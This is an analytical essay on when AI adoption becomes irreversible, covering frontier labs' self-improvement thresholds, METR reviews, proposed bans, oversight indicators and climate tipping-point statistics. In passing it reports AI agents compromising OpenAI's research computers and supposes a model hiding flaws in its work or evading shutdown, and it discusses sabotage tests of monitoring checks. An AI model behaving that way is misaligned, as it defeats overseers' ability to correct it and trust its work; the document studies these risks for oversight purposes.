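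METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is sensible, and it will grow as companies get better at automating research, because rivals would gain more from reading about their methods. Outsiders are therefore likely to see less of the evidence as their need for it increases.

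Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want more disclosure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how they divide up their computing power and how well people oversee the AI agents. It also plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

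Using a model internally is harder to reverse than it looks. The company can switch the model off in an afternoon, because it still controls the weights, but it would keep the algorithms the model had discovered, the code it had written and any successor it had helped to train. If the model had hidden a flaw in some of that work, people would have to find it.

### Where the companies draw the line

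Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) each specify a level of automated research that would call for extra precautions.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' worth fits into one | No fixed halt; the company assesses the danger in risk reports, with external review |
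| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
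| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In March 2025 it set two levels, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required safeguards at each. In February 2026 it dropped its central promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune (2026) recounted the change in June, when Anthropic was calling for the world to have the option of a pause.

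Measuring only how much research is automated can miss a large increase in its speed. In a review published in May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could become much faster before AI had fully automated it. Google DeepMind's figures, for example, show people contributing to 88% of code changes. That is far from full automation, but those people could still be working twice as fast as before.

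OpenAI's "Critical" level has drawn the harshest criticism. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI never precisely defined a generation of models, that the company alone decides whether it has crossed the line, and that the line comes too late. OpenAI would confirm the acceleration only after it had lasted seven months, which at five times the normal speed amounts to almost three years of ordinary progress. The framework also includes an earlier sign, an AI scientist that outperforms human ones, but OpenAI would have to judge that as well.

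### Tripwire or point of no return?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July "had crossed their early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the level its policy calls dramatic acceleration. But METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic could still have switched them off. So if Anthropic did cross the threshold in July, that was not a point of no return for the company.

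The threshold is better understood as a tripwire, which is useful only if it leaves enough time to react. METR published its judgement about the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At twice the usual pace, AI would make about 32 weeks of ordinary progress in that time. Noticing that the threshold has been crossed may also take longer in future. In a November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

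Suppose a company crosses its threshold nine months before its AI becomes impossible to control. If it needs four months to notice and two more to stop, it has three months to spare. A government that needs two years to stop the same company passed its point of no return fifteen months before the company reached the threshold. A threshold that gives the company enough time to act can therefore be useless to the government, which would need a much earlier one.

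Even the company's three months matter only if it is willing to use them. If a company stops alone, its competitors may continue, which was part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise. The companies also wrote these rules themselves and can change them as they approach a threshold. If a company would stop only if its rivals did, its last chance to stop is the last moment when they could all still agree to do so, and none of the thresholds in the table measures that.

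### Calls to forbid it

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. That may be late, because one extrapolation quoted by Mowshowitz has Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of that year.

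Burnham fears what could reasonably be called a "tipping point". Once AI does more than a certain share of the research, progress could keep accelerating by itself. That would not yet be a point of no return if people were still able and willing to turn off the data centres.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Reason objected in a headline that the original bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

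A narrower ban would still have to define what it forbids, and Lorica asks what should count as self-improvement. If the ban covered any AI that helps build its successor, every leading company would already be violating it, and Google DeepMind would have to stop using the tool that writes most of its code. A company could comply with a ban on research without human involvement by paying someone to approve every change without reading it. Kaplan's wording, that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", leaves the same loophole, because one person can nominally oversee almost any number of agents.

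How easily a ban could be enforced depends on how much computing power automated research needs, which is disputed. If it needs vast numbers of chips, inspectors could concentrate on a few companies and their data centres. If better software can make up for a shortage of chips, the research could move to smaller sites that are harder to find. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and their best open model was only about three months behind in early December. The length of any delay would depend on whether those developers could keep up that pace without new American models to learn from.

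## Proposed indicators and what they measure

An indicator is a measured quantity meant to show how near a point of no return is. For the pilots who first used the phrase, the fuel gauge was a partial indicator. Its reading changed long before the tank was empty, the pilot could see it, and it measured something the aircraft needed to get home. The pilot also had to work out the distance to the airfield and the speed and direction of the wind.

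An indicator for AI has to change early enough for someone to act on it, and someone with access has to be able to measure it. It also has to refer to a specific alternative that people could return to. Saying that a ministry is "70% dependent on AI" means little without knowing whether the ministry would go back to its own staff, to another supplier or to an older program.

An indicator also has to be hard to manipulate, because people who run AI systems may well gain from a reassuring number. For example, if a government rewarded departments for overruling their AI often, staff could reject every twentieth recommendation without reading it.

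Satisfying all of these conditions at once is difficult. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers about limits on automated research. One respondent said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that originally worried people.

### What capability scores leave out

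Most published numbers about AI measure capability, meaning how well a model does on tests in areas such as programming and science. They don't measure how easily an organization could stop using the model. Suppose two hospitals rent the same model, and one has kept 16 trained schedulers while the other has none. Only the first can stop using the model next month, although the model's test scores are the same for both.

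Capability still matters. A better model gives managers more reason to let staff go, and a model that could evade a shutdown would make the off switch useless. In the earlier example of the falling ball, a capability score corresponds to the ball's momentum, but the date of the point of no return also depends on the strength of the net. Finding that date also requires the reversal cost and the reversal time, which are properties of whoever is using the AI.

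Capability tests are an uncertain guide even to how much work AI could take over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that rising scores show AI getting closer to automating AI research, but not how far it still has to go. Real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than a test. Also, once models reach the top score on a test, the test cannot measure further improvement.

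### The timing test

Anyone who wants to correct a mistake has to notice it, decide what to do and then remove or replace the system. Let *D*, *C* and *R* be the time each of these takes, and let *T* be the time left before removal stops working. Correction is possible only if

*D* + *C* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose a public agency uses AI to process benefit claims. It would need 3 months to notice a serious fault, 6 to decide to give up the system and 18 to replace it, or 27 months in total. It would also need people who can process claims by hand until the replacement is ready, but they are retiring, and in 24 months too few will be left. So it is already too late to replace the system before the agency runs short of these people, even though they still work there and the fault may not have appeared yet.

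A better alarm would hardly help this agency, because even if it noticed the fault at once, it would still need 24 months and have no time to spare. Agreeing in advance what to do would help more, cutting the decision from six months to one and the total to 22. The agency could also pay some of the staff to stay for another six months, which would raise *T* to 30.

The test can also set the threshold for an alarm. If the agency has 40 people who can do the work by hand, needs at least 10, and loses five every four months, it has 24 months left. To have 27 months, it should have acted when it still had 44 people. If people were leaving twice as fast, it should have acted at 78. A fixed minimum number of staff would make a poor alarm, because the safe number depends on how fast people leave.

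Estimates of *R* can be much too high or much too low. The Pentagon replaced Claude much faster than one contractor had predicted, while TSB prepared its move for a long time and still ended up with a system that did not work. A week-long drill in which an agency runs part of its service without the AI would probably give better evidence than an estimate on paper. EU rules already require banks to test their exit plans.

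All three times can be short when one company controls everything. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research computers, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models intended for deployment.

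A narrow indicator can mislead. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in this kind of work fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. An indicator that tracked only Astra would have shown a sharp slowdown, even though the total computing power used for this work barely changed.

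### Silicon Boundaries

The most ambitious set of proposed thresholds is "Silicon Boundaries", which the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation, launched in March 2026 with the press release *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, 2026). A silicon boundary is a threshold beyond which the contribution of AI and related technologies to instability in society outweighs their benefits. The launch report, by Thomä and Caldecott, names nine categories covering information, social cohesion, politics, the economy, health, security, finance, rights and the environment.

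The report listed more than thirty boundaries but no thresholds for them. It showed global warming, with its limit of 1.5°C, beside screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power, whose limits it marked "???". By December the project's web page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, listed 45 boundaries, but the framework was still at version 0.1 and the researchers were working on thresholds. Without them, nobody can yet measure whether a country is within the boundaries.

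One of Thomä and Caldecott's boundaries directly concerns irreversibility. It covers AI systems that nobody can recall, such as agents built into a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers at once) with no single place to switch them off. An inspector could turn this into an indicator fairly easily by asking who can stop each system and having them try.

The project takes its central idea from planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits for nine processes such as climate change and freshwater use. The world had crossed seven of them by 2025. A boundary marks where the risk starts to become serious, which can be long before the last chance to act. The climate boundary, for example, is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, which the world passed in about 1988. Aengenheyster and colleagues put the point of no return for keeping warming below 2°C at 2035 in one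 scenario, nearly half a century later.

A society that crossed a silicon boundary could also recover if it found that AI was doing more harm than good and restricted it. Thomä and Caldecott ask how societies that have crossed a boundary can return to safety, but they also warn that crossing one may, in some cases, lead to irreversible change. The press release's headline makes that possibility the main point.

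For Thomä, the crucial difference is that climate thresholds are fixed ("The physics does not negotiate") while silicon boundaries move. This exaggerates the contrast a little. Governments did negotiate the 1.5°C limit, and scientists are unsure how much warming would destabilise the ice sheets. But a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever people emit it, whereas an hour of screen time could be spent on a video call to a grandparent or on propaganda.

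Because the boundaries move, measuring AI use alone would not be enough. A country whose schools, courts and regulators improved quickly could use more AI and still move further from the boundary. The researchers would have to measure those institutions too, and their three-year programme includes scoring by experts. That may be the only practical method, but some of the thresholds would then be expert opinions expressed as numbers.

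### Delegation and override rates

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest measuring the share of actions in software operations that AI tools initiate and the rate at which people override them. These actions might include releasing new code, repairing a fault or giving someone a password. An organisation's own logs should contain most of the data. Shu and Wei set no thresholds and leave later research to find the point at which human oversight stops having any practical effect.

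The share of work started by AI is more useful when compared with how much of that work people could take over. If a benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month and its staff could process at most 4,000 more than they do now, it can no longer return to fully manual processing once AI handles more than 40% of claims. An agency with more spare staff could let AI handle 70% and still be able to return.

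Override rates are harder to interpret. If staff overruled 10% of the AI's decisions last year and 1% this year, the AI may have improved and now be wrong only 1% of the time. Or it may still be wrong 10% of the time, and staff now catch only one mistake in ten. Shu and Wei warn about the second possibility, in which people "merely ratify" the machine's decisions because they lack the time or information to disagree.

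Planting mistakes would separate the two cases. Airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether the operator notices. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies do something similar by instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and recording how often their checks catch it. A fall in the number of planted mistakes that people catch would be a clear reason to act, and staff could not improve the figure by rejecting decisions at random.

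A steady override rate can also hide a growing danger. If each action has probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in *N* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p*, the chance that a single action fails, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over a thousand actions and 63% over a hundred thousand. The chance rises because people are using the AI a hundred times as much, even though it is just as reliable as before.

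For this reason Shu and Wei want AI to have no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure or selling off large financial holdings. This amounts to a threshold of zero. Companies could check whether they meet it with what Chan and colleagues call permission lists, which record the actions an AI may take and how much human approval each one needs. Somebody would have to decide which decisions are too costly to reverse, and human approval can be a formality here too.

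### Measures of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. They include tests, staff surveys, and records of how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its budget between people and computing power. Some would reveal commercial secrets, so the paper suggests that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. It also recommends interpreting the metrics together. For example, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is worrying if defects in AI-generated work are also rising.

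Campbell reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. When Claude leads, it does most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person can do all of this without understanding what Claude did.

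They also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its published metrics would make it slow down, although the companies' safety frameworks contain separate thresholds. It is hard to see how the companies could choose a value from the 26% figure alone, because the share of research Claude leads doesn't show how much the remaining research depends on it. A company that lost Claude tomorrow might be able to continue even if Claude had led 60% of its research, while a company at 26% might not if that share included everything the rest depended on.

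OpenAI's figures on office hours give a small clue about how easily it could return to working without AI agents. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with experiments. Attendance has fallen this year as researchers take their problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding sessions. The decline is a sign that the agents are useful, as OpenAI says, but also that an alternative to them is disappearing. A team could presumably restart its sessions in a week while the people who ran them are still there.

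Outsiders have trouble getting even basic measurements. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at close to 2, the level in the company's own threshold, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The best outside measurement available therefore cannot establish whether Anthropic has reached that threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for this work but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's results could deny it access in the future.

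Bodkin and colleagues propose an indicator called a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, work on it would stop until somebody could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. The audit measures whether a team understands its own research. A company would need that understanding to go back, since people who don't understand a change will struggle to undo it safely.

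The audits rely on samples. If people fail to understand one contribution in ten, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand one in twenty, it takes 45 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time but only 150 hours of the company's. They admit that a pilot that found no problems would be ambiguous, because the staff might have understood their work or the audit might have been too easy.

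### Clocks

The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, uses a single number, minutes to midnight, to represent how close we are to the point at which uncontrolled AGI could do significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later it stood at 20, after a four-minute jump that IMD (2025) attributed to a new phase in AI development and deployment. IMD moved it to 18 in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

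The clock's minutes do not correspond to a fixed amount of real time. At the pace of its first year, the clock would reach midnight two years after March 2026, but at the pace of the following six months it would take four and a half years. IMD does not claim to predict anything and compares forecasting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.

IMD's reading combines the sophistication of AI, its autonomy, its ability to act in the physical world and the state of regulation. IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgement. The dashboard is private, so outsiders cannot recalculate the reading or tell how much of a change in it comes from better AI and how much from weaker laws. Those two causes would need different remedies.

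When IMD first set the clock, Michael Wade, who directs one of the school's research centres, said that "we're not past the point of no return" (quoted in Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*). He named effective, coordinated regulation as a means of avoiding that point. But midnight on the clock marks where serious harm becomes possible, and no reading shows where regulation would stop working.

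The older Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept since 1947, has the same limitation. It has moved back eight times and forward 18, according to ITWeb, and has ranged from 17 minutes before midnight in 1991 to 85 seconds in 2026. A clock like this can help by drawing attention to a danger, but an agency could not use it to decide when to start replacing a system.

### The proposals compared

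Several of these proposals measure something real, but few specify a threshold for action. The drill comes closest to measuring reversal time, but it interrupts a working service, and managers who expect to do badly have good reason to postpone it.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | Data so far | Way back it refers to | Reading that calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | AI companies, outside testers | Plentiful | None | None without data on the user |
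| Silicon Boundaries | Researchers, regulators | Categories, but no thresholds | Mostly unspecified | None yet |
| Share of work AI starts | The organisation using it | Internal logs | Staff taking over | More work than staff could absorb |
| Override rate | The organisation using it | Internal logs | People stopping a bad decision | None set; a fall in planted mistakes caught would be one |
| Permission lists | AI companies, other users | Few published | Human approval | Any AI authority over irreversible actions |
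| Share of research AI leads | AI companies, visiting evaluators | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | None | None set |
| Comprehension audits | Independent auditors | None; a pilot is proposed | People who can undo the work | A failed audit |
| AI Safety Clock | IMD | Readings since 2024 | Regulation, in general | None set |
| Drills without AI | The organisation, its regulator | Rare | Staff or a replacement system | *D* + *C* + *R* close to *T* |

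## Statistical warning signs before a system tips

A drill without AI shows how long a service takes to recover today. Climate scientists and ecologists, who have the best-developed science of forecasting thresholds, have tried to use changes in recovery time to predict when a system will stop recovering at all.

### Slower recovery

A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge. If someone gradually flattens the bowl, the marble takes longer to return, and once one side is level it rolls away. Lakes, forests and ocean currents can also recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach some tipping points, which researchers call critical slowing down.

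We can't disturb an ocean and time its recovery, but the weather constantly gives it small random shocks. If the ocean recovers slowly, the effect of last month's shock remains when this month's arrives. Successive measurements then resemble each other more closely, and the swings get bigger. Both are early-warning signals, which are statistical changes in a system's fluctuations that can precede a tipping point.

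The return rate, α, measures how fast a system recovers. A time *t* after a small shock, the fraction of the disturbance that remains is e^(−α*t*). If α is 0.5 a year, half of the disturbance has gone after about 17 months. If α is 0.4, that takes 21 months, and if α is zero, the system does not recover. For measurements taken at an interval δ, the correlation between each one and the next is

ρ = e^(−αδ),

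which gets closer to 1 as α gets closer to zero.

To predict a date, a forecaster also has to know how α will fall. Forecasters usually assume that a steadily changing condition will make the system's stable state meet an unstable one and disappear, as the bottom of the bowl does when the side flattens. Under these assumptions, α near the tipping point is proportional to the square root of the condition's distance from its tipping value, so α² falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at the tipping point.

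Suppose α falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per year over three years. Its square then falls from 0.25 to 0.16, or by 0.03 a year. At that pace, α reaches zero in another 5.3 years. Most of the slowing comes late, as α takes three years to fall by the first 0.1 but only four months to fall by the last 0.1.

The forecast is very sensitive to errors. If the second figure is wrong by 0.05, so that α is really 0.35 or 0.45, the system tips after 2.9 or 12.8 years.

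In practice the error would probably be much larger than 0.05. With monthly data, the correlation in this example rises only from 0.959 to 0.967. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the standard error of such an estimate as √((1 − ρ²)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation and *n* is the number of measurements. For ten years of monthly data, the standard error is about 0.026, more than three times the change the forecaster is trying to detect.

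Measuring every day instead of every month would hardly help, because each measurement would be almost the same as the one before. The record has to be long enough for the system to recover from many shocks. A disturbance shrinks to a little over a third of its original size in a time of 1/α. By the same formula, reducing the standard error to an eighth of α requires a record about 128 times that long, which is 320 years if α is 0.4 per year. If a disturbance shrinks that much in a week, the record must cover about two and a half years.

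### The Atlantic dispute

The best-known attempt to predict the timing of a tipping point this way concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. The northward flow brings salt, which makes the water dense enough to sink and keeps the circulation going. Fresh water from melting ice can weaken the flow, which then brings less salt and weakens further. In many climate models, the circulation has two stable states, one of which is a collapsed state.

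Scientists have monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, adjusted for global warming. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation over a moving 50-year window and found that both had left their normal range by about 1970. By fitting a model of a system approaching a tipping point, they forecast a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, though with only medium confidence.

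Even if their model is right, there is only a limited period for a warning. They estimate that with 50 years of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable roughly 60 years before the tipping point. They also estimate that about 20 years before that point, the circulation is so unstable that a random fluctuation could easily tip it early.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. It gave a tipping date every time. A simpler method that extrapolates the correlation gave one in about three quarters of cases, and a third method, designed to allow for changes in the random shocks, in about half. All three methods assume a tipping point exists, so they are poor tests of whether one does.

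Ben-Yami and colleagues also doubted that past trends would continue. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen in a fairly straight line since 1850. That will continue only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing use of fossil fuels. Sea temperature is also an uncertain substitute for the strength of a current, and the large increase in measurements since the nineteenth century can itself change the fluctuations in the record. Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably estimate the date from historical data, even if the circulation does have a tipping point.

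This seems a decisive objection to the date, but it doesn't settle whether the circulation is becoming less stable, which researchers still dispute. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that recent work has found both signs of destabilisation and new mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation.

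Newer statistical methods are better at detecting an approaching tipping point than at dating it. The method in Masuda (2026), *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, raises an alarm only if the variance grows at an accelerating rate, as theory predicts, and not if a straight line fits about as well. In 100 simulations of a simple system, it detected the tipping point every time before the system reached it, but the estimates made at the earliest alarms put the tipping point much closer than it was. The simulations also supplied 100 measurements at each of up to 50 settings, with the system at rest at each one, whereas the Atlantic provides a single record of constantly changing conditions.

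Another approach is to look for signs specific to the system. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) and found that the fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum beforehand. The usual statistical signals in the same simulation depended on which years the researchers analysed. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) used a more detailed ocean simulation, in which the Gulf Stream shifted 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Such signs are easier to interpret than a rise in variance, but only someone with a good model of the ocean would know to look for them.

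### Fast changes and chance shocks

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, argues that the Atlantic dispute is part of a wider problem. Slowing down is a reliable sign only if the system keeps up with changing conditions, and people are adding greenhouse gases to the air much faster than the deep ocean can adjust. In Lohmann's simulations of a simple system under fast change, fluctuations did not clearly grow until long after conditions had passed the tipping point.

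A late warning can still be useful, because the system may take a while to move to its new state and people can sometimes bring it back by quickly reversing the conditions that tipped it. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), quick action could rescue a coral reef that has tipped but is still moving to a different state. The point of no return for people managing the reef would then come after the tipping point.

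For the same reason, a brief overshoot does not necessarily tip a system. Mathematicians have found that the size of a safe overshoot varies with the inverse square of its duration, so a system that can survive eight years at one unit beyond its tipping point can survive about four years at four units beyond it. Lambiotte's simulated population likewise went back to working without AI if the AI's temporary advantage ended soon enough.

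A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, even if they never reach an ordinary tipping point. If someone carries the bowl across a room slowly, the marble stays in it, but a sudden jerk can leave the marble behind even though the bowl keeps its shape. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model of the earth's temperature in which the critical rate of change is about 0.175. The temperature adjusts to the new conditions at a rate of 0.16 but tips at 0.18. A government that watched only the level of the conditions, and not how fast they were changing, would think it had more time than it did.

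A large enough random shock can also tip a system by throwing the marble over the rim. Fang and colleagues explain that the usual warning signs do not work in either case, because they rely on the system staying close to a stable state and returning to it after small disturbances. The bowl may be as deep as ever just before the shock.

Lohmann's other objections apply even when change is slow. A system may have several alternative states, and critical slowing down does not show which one it will move to. In simulations, for example, the Greenland ice sheet can collapse completely, or survive only in the north or only in the south. The same warning could precede a minor change or a catastrophe. Scientists need a detailed model of the ice sheet to tell which is coming, which Lohmann calls a catch-22 because part of the appeal of early-warning signals was that they seemed to make such models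 unnecessary.

Nobody can check the method against past cases of climate systems tipping because of human emissions either, since there are none. Lohmann concludes that the theory would have to be very strong to make up for this, and that signals are convincing only when observations, theory, physical understanding and realistic models agree.

### When one system tips another

Warning time can be much shorter when one system depends on another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) examines a slow system that can tip a faster one. For instance, the melting Greenland ice sheet could tip the Atlantic circulation by releasing fresh water, most of it during the sheet's collapse.

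In a hypothetical case, warming pushes an ice sheet towards its tipping point over a thousand years, the ice sheet then collapses within a century, and the melting stops an ocean current halfway through that century. Someone monitoring only the current may see nothing unusual for the first thousand years. The warning would then come during the collapse, decades at most before the current stops.

Ashwin and colleagues measured this effect by testing how well forecasts based on the return rate separated simulations that tipped from ones that did not. For a single system under steadily worsening conditions, the forecasts were good shortly before the tipping point, but their quality fell quickly at longer lead times. When a slow system affected a fast one only while the slow system was tipping, forecasts for the fast system were no better than guesses. The forecasts kept some skill when the influence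 was more even, because the fast system then had time to show warning signs.

In principle, people could get more warning by also monitoring the slow system, if they know which one it is. The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose AI research speeds up gradually for ten years, then passes a threshold and accelerates sharply over 18 months. New hacking tools then appear so fast that hospitals can no longer recover from one attack before the next. A health ministry that tracked only hospitals' recovery times might see them stay stable for ten years, and then have a few months to act.

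### Testing signals on known collapses

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that relied on a mistake about probability known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The prosecution had shown that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description, and treated this as proof that someone who did match was very unlikely to be innocent. But if one innocent person in a million matches a description, about five people in a city of five million will match it by chance.

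*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that researchers can commit this fallacy when they test warning signals on historical collapses. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), for example, describes attempts to "predict" ancient climate changes from the geological data that preceded them, including an excellent prediction of the end of a warm period 34 million years ago. Such tests show how often a signal precedes a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a signal, which also depends on how many stable systems give the same signal.

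Studying only past collapses can even produce apparent warning signals where there was nothing to detect. A system that tips purely by chance usually does so after an exceptional run of shocks in one direction. According to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), this run raises the variance, which can look like a valid warning in hindsight. Someone watching at the time could not have known that the run would continue.

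A fairer test of warning signals includes systems that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) examined whether temperature signals distinguished honey bee colonies that later collapsed from ones that did not. The signals did not separate the two groups well enough for a beekeeper to act on them.

Studies of people face the same difficulty. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing down in 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students on a learning website. They calculated six indicators for each student, including the correlation between successive scores. They counted a warning when an indicator differed from its earlier average by more than two standard deviations at least twice in a row. By this standard, 88.2% of the students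 had warnings, mostly in the second half of their time on the site.

But the researchers describe the whole sample as students who dropped out, so they had no comparison group, and the published figures don't show how often the method flags students who stay. Suppose 10 of 100 students will drop out, and the method flags 88.2% of those 10. If it also flags 10% of the others, about half of the flagged students will drop out. If it flags 80% of the others, only 11% of the flagged students will drop out, hardly more than the 10% in the whole group.

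The timing of the warnings is not very strong evidence either. The method used a starting window of 50 problems, and students solved an average of 178, so it could give hardly any warnings in the first quarter. Warnings also peaked in the third quarter and fell slightly in the last, when students were closest to leaving.

Saqr and colleagues also report that about 14.5% of the students had warnings only in the first half and did not go on to drop out. In the cases of this kind that they analysed, scores later rose in 59%. They suggest that a student may become unstable just before a breakthrough as well as before giving up. This is consistent with the theory, but it means a teacher who receives a warning does not know whether to worry.

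### Could the method work for AI?

Most of the AI decisions that people might want to reverse don't meet the conditions for a statistical warning. Some are single events with no telltale fluctuations beforehand, such as a company publishing a model's weights, a government signing a ten-year contract, or a hospital dismissing its schedulers.

The gradual changes are more promising, but the records are too short. Suppose the backlog at a benefits agency takes a month to shrink to about a third of its size after a disruption. By the earlier calculation, estimating its return rate to within an eighth would take more than ten years of data. In that time the agency would probably change its AI model many times, along with its staff and benefit rules, leaving no stable period to measure. The deskilling threshold in Park and colleagues' model is even harder to detect from school tests, because the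 PISA scores they used provide at most seven readings per country.

People also respond to warnings, and Jedlička says this can make a forecast turn out wrong. Saqr and colleagues note that students or teachers who see a warning may change their behaviour, which could hide the signal or create a new one. In a simulation by Ashwin and colleagues, conditions worsened almost to the tipping point and then improved, so extrapolating from just before the improvement falsely predicted a collapse. That would be a good outcome for a government that had acted on the warning, but it would make the forecasting method look bad and could lead people to ignore the next warning.

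It is also uncertain whether a particular use of AI has a tipping point. A country could become steadily more dependent on AI, with reversal getting a little harder each year, and pass its point of no return when reversal became harder than it could manage. Its recovery from small shocks would not have to change suddenly. A method that assumes a tipping point could still give a date for one, as happened with Ben-Yami and colleagues' artificial records.

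Measuring recovery may be more useful than the statistics. An agency head, unlike an oceanographer, can cause a small shock on purpose, such as a one-day drill every three months, and record how long the backlog takes to clear. If that took four days in January, five in April and eight in July, the agency would have good reason to find out why. It might have received more claims, or it might be losing the people who can do the work by hand.

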